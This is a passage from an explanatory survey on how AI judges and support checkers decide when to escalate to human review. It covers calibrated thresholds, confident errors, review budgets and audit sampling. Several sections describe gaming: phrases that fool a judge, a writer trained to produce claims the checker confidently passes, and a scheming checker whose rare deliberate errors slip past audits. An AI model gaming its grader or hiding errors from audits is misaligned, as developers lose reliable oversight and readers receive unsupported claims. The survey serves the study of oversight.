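A trusted grader can limit the damage if it steps in often enough. In one arithmetic experiment in the survey, researchers alternated a flawed grader with a perfect one. Using the perfect grader every ten steps turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required the perfect grader every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. If the trusted grader were a person reading citations, they would have to read half of the training data.

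Repairing the checker helps for a while. In another experiment, researchers found phrases that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. False passes fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the repaired judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They compared how likely the writer was to produce certain answers with and without seeing the rubric. The difference shrank as training worked. In all four main runs, it closely followed the panel's score, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. They haven't shown that the method works for citations.

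People can also check a sample of newly accepted claims during training. In a 450-step run, checking 100 accepted claims every 25 steps would mean checking 1,800 claims, which would take about 71 hours at the pace of the DeepMind experiment's raters. A sample of 100 would reveal a rise in unsupported claims from 5% to 20%, but not from 5% to 8%. If they found such a rise, the developer could return to an earlier version of the writer and change the checker before continuing.

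## Does escalation reach the errors that matter?

Under escalation, people never see an unsupported claim that the checker passes with high confidence. The errors they can correct therefore depend on where the developer sets the threshold and how well the checker's low confidence predicts its mistakes. In the DeepMind experiment, about three fifths of the errors left after the split were in sentences the AI had decided alone.

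### Setting a threshold

To set a threshold, a developer needs items that people have already judged. The checker judges the same items and gives a confidence for each verdict. For any threshold, the developer can measure the share of items with confidence above it (the coverage) and how often the checker agrees with people on those items. The obvious choice is the lowest threshold at which agreement meets the target, because it leaves people the least to read.

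A threshold that only just meets the target on the labelled items may have done so by luck, so it can miss the target on new items. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how often this happens when GPT-4 judges which of two summaries is better. The target was 90% agreement with people, and across 1,000 random splits of the data, the threshold met it on new items in only 47.5% of runs.

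Their own method leaves a margin for luck. For each threshold, it takes the n labelled items above it and counts the disagreements with people. It then finds the highest true disagreement rate R that is still plausible, meaning the largest R for which

P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ observed disagreements) ≥ δ

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong about the threshold. Suppose the target is 90% agreement, δ is 10% and 200 labelled items lie above the threshold. The simple rule would allow 20 disagreements. Under the stricter rule the checker may disagree with people on at most 14.

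The method starts at a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step, keeping the last value before R exceeds the allowed rate. Because the order is fixed in advance, trying many thresholds doesn't raise the chance that one passes by luck. With δ at 10%, at least 90% of calibration sets should produce a threshold that meets the target on new items. In the test on summaries, 90.8% did.

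### Simulated annotators

The guarantee holds even if the checker's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, but the threshold then has to be so strict that the checker decides few items. Jung and colleagues found that the usual measures of confidence were far too high. On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, whether they used the probability it assigned to its verdict or asked it to state its confidence as a number.

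Their alternative, called simulated annotators, gives the judge a few examples of one person's past choices and asks for a verdict, then repeats this with examples from four other people. The method averages the judge's probabilities over the five prompts and uses the highest average as the confidence, so confidence is low when the five simulated people disagree. This reduced the gap for GPT-4 to 9.5 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from varying the prompt, because examples with random labels reduced the gap to 11.3 points.

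Jung and colleagues then used three judges in sequence. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged each pair first. If it wasn't confident, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 wasn't confident either, to GPT-4. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs when it had to judge them all. With a target of 80% agreement, the three judges exceeded the target and decided 79.1% of the pairs, of which Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 decided 88.1%. Raising the target to 85% lowered the share of pairs they decided to 63.2%.

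No person judged the remaining pairs, so the study doesn't show what human review would have added. It suggests the review would have been hard, because annotators agreed less on those pairs. At a target of 90%, 81.5% of annotators backed the majority label on the pairs the judges left undecided, compared with 90.2% on the pairs they decided.

A guarantee about a support checker's agreement rate doesn't limit the most important error, which is passing unsupported claims. When most claims have support, a checker that passes everything can still meet the agreement target. To limit this error, a developer has to calibrate on unsupported claims alone, as Goo and colleagues did.

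### When new claims differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source, in the same mix, as the labelled ones. A new writer breaks this assumption. Jung and colleagues tested a mild case by splitting the chat models in their data into two groups, setting thresholds on answers from one group and applying them to answers from the other. The guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. This is reassuring for a switch between similar writers, but a much stronger writer may make errors that are harder to spot.

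Even a change in the mix of items can affect how well a threshold works. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used the decision model Jev as the first judge and a stronger language model as the second. The team chose thresholds on 96 labelled pairs of answers, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with objectively right answers. With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, the threshold was 0.7. On new pairs from the easier benchmark, the two judges together scored 0.8 points above GPT-5.6 alone. On new JudgeBench pairs, they scored 4.8 points below it, well over the 2-point loss the team had allowed.

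Training a writer against the checker is a more serious problem, because the writer learns to produce claims that the checker confidently passes. Suppose the checker's confident verdicts are wrong on 3% of ordinary claims but on 40% of claims that add an invented detail to a true statement. If claims with invented details make up 2% of the confident verdicts when the developer sets the threshold, the error rate is 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 3.7%. If training raises their share to 25%, the error rate rises to about 12.3%, even though the checker and threshold haven't changed. The human labels don't reveal this increase because they were collected on the old writer's claims.

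Jung and colleagues' test didn't include a writer trained in this way. In an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak grader's newly awarded credits became less and less accurate during training, which suggests that the shift can be large.

### Looking for evidence before giving up

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, extended the approach to questions with right and wrong answers. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty is too high, the system searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the judge's uncertainty then exceeds a second threshold, it abstains and flags the answer for human review, though the study included no reviewers.

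Searching often increased coverage substantially. With an allowed error rate of 20%, an 8-billion-parameter judge covered 7% of one set of questions from memory and 82% with search. Search results could also raise the judge's uncertainty, as they did on 14% to 29% of items, which is why the second threshold is needed.

Coverage was much lower when the writer was stronger or the target was stricter. The table shows the share of answers that one judge, Qwen3-14B, decided for a writer with 8 billion parameters and for one with 70 billion.

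| Question set | 8B writer, 10% error allowed | 70B writer, 10% error allowed | 8B writer, 20% error allowed | 70B writer, 20% error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| PopQA | 89% | 4% | 100% | 77% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 5% | 81% | 51% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 7% | 86% | 53% |

With a 5% error rate allowed, the judge covered at most 21% of any set. A 20% error rate would be far too high for screening citations, so with judges of this size, people would still have to do most of the work.

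The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every setting, even when the team repeated the searches three months later and got largely different pages. However, "error" means disagreement with another small model that had compared each answer with the answer key. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. Badshah and colleagues report a stricter variant that corrects for this.

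When an extract is inconclusive, a support checker could read the whole cited page and escalate only if the page is also inconclusive. It can't search the rest of the web, because only the cited page counts.

### Errors made with high confidence

A carefully set threshold limits how many confident verdicts are wrong, but the wrong ones that remain still don't reach a person. The main objection to escalation is that these may include the worst mistakes.

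Li and colleagues provide the most recent measurements, from September 2026. They gave Jev 1,850 pairs of answers to compare and 3,000 answers from HaluEval. The HaluEval task is closer to a support check, because the judge decides whether the supplied evidence backs an answer. At a confidence of 0.9 or more, Jev was right on 94.7% of items and GPT-6 on 94.4% of the same items. Below 0.9, Jev was right on 67.7% and GPT-6 on 75.0%.

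Those figures show that Jev's confidence is useful, but the share of errors above the threshold varies considerably. The shares for HaluEval and for all items can be calculated from the published counts.

| Items | Jev's confidence at least 0.9 | Wrong among these | Share of all Jev's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (ordinary preferences) | 1,130 of 1,500 | 20 (1.8%) | 19% |
| JudgeBench (difficult correctness) | 123 of 350 | 7 (5.7%) | 11% |
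| HaluEval (answers against evidence) | 2,491 of 3,000 | 171 (6.9%) | 45% |
| All | 3,744 of 4,850 | 198 (5.3%) | 36% |

A developer who escalated everything below 0.9 would reach most of the errors on pairs of answers, but only a little over half of those on HaluEval. Some of the HaluEval errors come from wrong labels in the benchmark. A team member rechecked part of the benchmark without seeing the labels or the verdicts. On the 240 HaluEval answers in that part, only 10 of Jev's 30 errors were still errors under the corrected labels.

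A stronger judge doesn't necessarily help with this problem. When each model judged the pairs once, confident errors made up 12% to 21% of Jev's errors, depending on the benchmark, compared with 25% to 41% of GPT-6's and 53% to 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-6 makes fewer errors than Jev on the hard pairs, but a smaller share of them can be identified by low confidence.

The Carnegie Mellon team lists no support from TypeSafe, which sells Jev, but it received API credits from OpenAI, which makes GPT-6, the reference model. The results don't obviously favour either company, since GPT-6 was accurate but expensive, while Jev was cheap but weak at mathematics, code and logic.

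A further test by Li and colleagues is more worrying for training. They varied how elaborately the right and wrong answers were written while keeping their content the same. Jev's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the right answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of the time when the wrong answer was. Raising the threshold to 0.99 removed most of these errors, but would have sent 76% of such pairs to the second judge. The test did not involve a writer trained to exploit this weakness, but rewarding a writer with Jev's verdicts would encourage it to learn the style.

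A checker's confidence can also be no help in finding its errors. When Jev judged 200 general answers without a source, it was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and it was no more confident when right than when wrong. Support checkers have the advantage of always having a source, but on 400 summaries judged against the original document, Jev still matched the human label only 69.8% of the time.

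Passing confident items to a second model wouldn't fix much, which fits the overlap between judges' errors described earlier. On the 2,332 items where Jev's confidence was 1, Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two. On about 50 items, they agreed with each other but not with the label. If those labels are correct, only a person could have caught the mistakes.

Where Jev was weak, the threshold protected accuracy, but only by escalating most pairs. In a live test on 570 new pairs, Jev alone was right on 76.1% and GPT-6 on 90.2%. With thresholds set on 100 labelled pairs for each of two types of question, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly and escalated 74% of the pairs. That still saved a quarter of GPT-6's fee. Human reviewers in GPT-6's place would have had to read about three quarters of the material.

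### Ranking claims for a fixed number of reviews

Many projects have a review budget, a fixed share of items that people have time to check, so they can't use a threshold to set how much people read. Reviewers start with the most suspicious item and stop when time runs out. How many errors they catch then depends on how well the items are ranked.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested rankings on about 6,100 questions that require a calculation from company filings. Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered each question. Wang then had the models answer questions eight more times and counted an answer as confident if all eight repeats matched it. Depending on the model, 5% to 19% of all answers were confident and wrong.

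The ways of ranking answers that take the least computation use the model's output. One is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives to "true". Another combines this probability with those of the words in the answer. Wang compared both with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One probe uses the activations computed while the model writes its answer, and the other uses those computed just before it starts. The table shows the share of confident errors that each ranking caught when reviewers read 20% of the answers.

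| Model | Model's own true-or-false rating | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

Picking 20% of the answers at random would catch about 20% of the confident errors. Output signals were hardly better than chance for two of the models. They were worse than chance for Llama because they flagged answers that Llama was visibly unsure of. The probes did better, catching 26% to 40% of the confident errors, but reviewers would still not read most of them.

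Wang measured the confidence of the model that wrote the answer, whereas escalation normally uses a checker's confidence in its verdict. A developer could train a similar probe on a checker but would have to test it separately. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which companies don't offer for models they sell through an API. Developers also have to train probes on labelled answers of the same kind. When Wang trained a probe on one set of financial questions and used it on another, it usually did worse than the output signals. On the second set, which had fewer errors, the probes' advantage within the review budget wasn't clear.

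### When a review is worth its cost

A developer who can choose the budget has to compare the cost of reviews with the cost of errors. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, apply this comparison to content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks the rules. The plain form of the rule is to escalate when

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a review

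If a checker's confidence is calibrated, the developer should escalate a verdict when the expected harm from an error exceeds the cost of a review. If a review costs $2 and an unsupported claim in a medical answer does $50 of harm, that means escalating any verdict with a confidence below 0.96. If the error costs only $3, the threshold falls to 0.33, and no review is worthwhile because the confidence of a yes-or-no verdict is never below 0.5. The formula that Bachar and colleagues print counts the benefit of a caught error twice, so it leads to more escalation than this rule does.

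Wrong passes and wrong rejections usually have different costs, so they need different thresholds for human review. Suppose a wrong pass costs $50 and a wrong rejection costs $1, because the writer only has to find another citation. If a review costs $2, a pass with a 5% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing, but a rejection with a 40% chance of being wrong isn't.

The plain rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they aren't, the benefit of a review is the difference between their accuracy and the checker's, multiplied by the cost of an error. On the DeepMind sentences that went to people, perfect reviewers would have been worthwhile whenever an error cost more than about 2.5 times as much as a review. The human majority was only about 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI, so an error had to cost more than about 9 times as much as a review for human review to be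 worthwhile.

Reviews are also worth more when the reviewer can do something about the error, according to Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They rank answers by

review value = chance of being wrong × ease of correction × severity / cost of review

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being wrong because it extends a finding beyond the group studied, and a reviewer could rarely tell from the evidence how to rewrite it. Another has a 60% chance of containing a wrong number, which the reviewer could correct at once from the cited table. The paper's values for ease and severity are 0.09 and 2 for the first answer, and 1 and 1 for the second. With equal review costs, the review values are 0.16 and 0.60, so the reviewer should start with the second answer even though the first is more likely to be wrong.

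The team tested the idea on 720 answers, half of which it had made wrong on purpose, with 144 reviews available. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value both sent about 40% of the wrong answers to the reviewer, the most that 144 reviews could cover. But ranking by risk led to about 43 corrections, while ranking by review value led to about 102.

The corrections were simulated, with no human reviewers, and the team, from the company Tynapse, chose the ease and severity values itself. This ranking left all 60 answers with a stretched finding unread. When errors are weighted by severity, the share it left unreviewed was 12 percentage points higher than under the ranking by risk.

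How well the argument applies to citations depends on the reviewer's job. The experiment gives credit for correcting a wrong answer but not for withholding it. A reviewer who screens answers before publication can remove an unsupported claim without knowing what should replace it, so a claim that is hard to correct may still be well worth reviewing. Ease of correction matters much more when the reviewer has to fix the report.

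One human decision can sometimes change many outcomes. The moderation model of Bachar and colleagues can mark a case as inconclusive either because evidence is missing or because the rules don't cover it. They propose sending cases with missing evidence to a senior reviewer and using the others to improve the rules. Support checks have similar gaps in their rules, such as whether to assume a reader knows that three named films form a trilogy. One ruling could settle every claim of that type, whereas a queue sorted by confidence might send those claims one at a time to different reviewers.

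### Auditing the confident verdicts

Developers can't learn the error rate of a checker's confident verdicts from the escalated claims, no matter how many of those people read. To estimate that rate, people also have to read a random sample of the claims above the threshold.

If people read 300 of them and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below about 1%. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that still gives a clean sample 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%, which is the developer's 95% confidence limit. This is the exact binomial bound, which Badshah and colleagues also use to set their thresholds. One mistake in the sample raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

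If a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of the verdicts are wrong would therefore take about 3,000 readings with no errors, or roughly 119 hours at the pace of the DeepMind raters.

A 1% limit on the error rate still allows up to 1,000 wrong verdicts in 100,000. An audit of this size would probably also miss rare, deliberate errors, as in the earlier example of a scheming checker. It can also miss errors concentrated in a small group of claims. For example, if claims that need a calculation make up 0.5% of the confident verdicts and the checker is wrong on half of them, the overall error rate is 0.25%, and a sample of 300 will contain no mistakes about 47% of the time. A developer who suspects such a group has to sample it separately.

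A low error rate among confident passes also doesn't mean that the checker catches unsupported claims. Suppose a careful writer produces 10,000 claims, of which 75 lack support, and the checker confidently passes 50 of those 75 and rejects the other 25. Only about 0.5% of the passes are wrong, and an audit of 300 passes would find no errors about 22% of the time. Yet the false pass rate, the share of unsupported claims that the checker passes, is 67%. To measure that rate, the developer needs enough unsupported claims, which here means collecting them on purpose or writing them.

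Auditors' mistakes also weaken the result. If auditors notice only half of the unsupported claims, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 2% instead of 1%. Auditors should also read without seeing the checker's verdict.

A clean audit applies only to the writer and the period it covered, so the developer has to repeat it during training. Each audit also supplies human labels on the current writer's claims. The developer can combine these with the labels from escalated claims to reset the threshold using claims like those the checker is now judging. The developer has to give audited claims more weight, because each represents many confident verdicts that nobody read. If 300 audited claims stand for 9,000 confident ones, each should count 30 times, while an escalated claim that people have read counts once.
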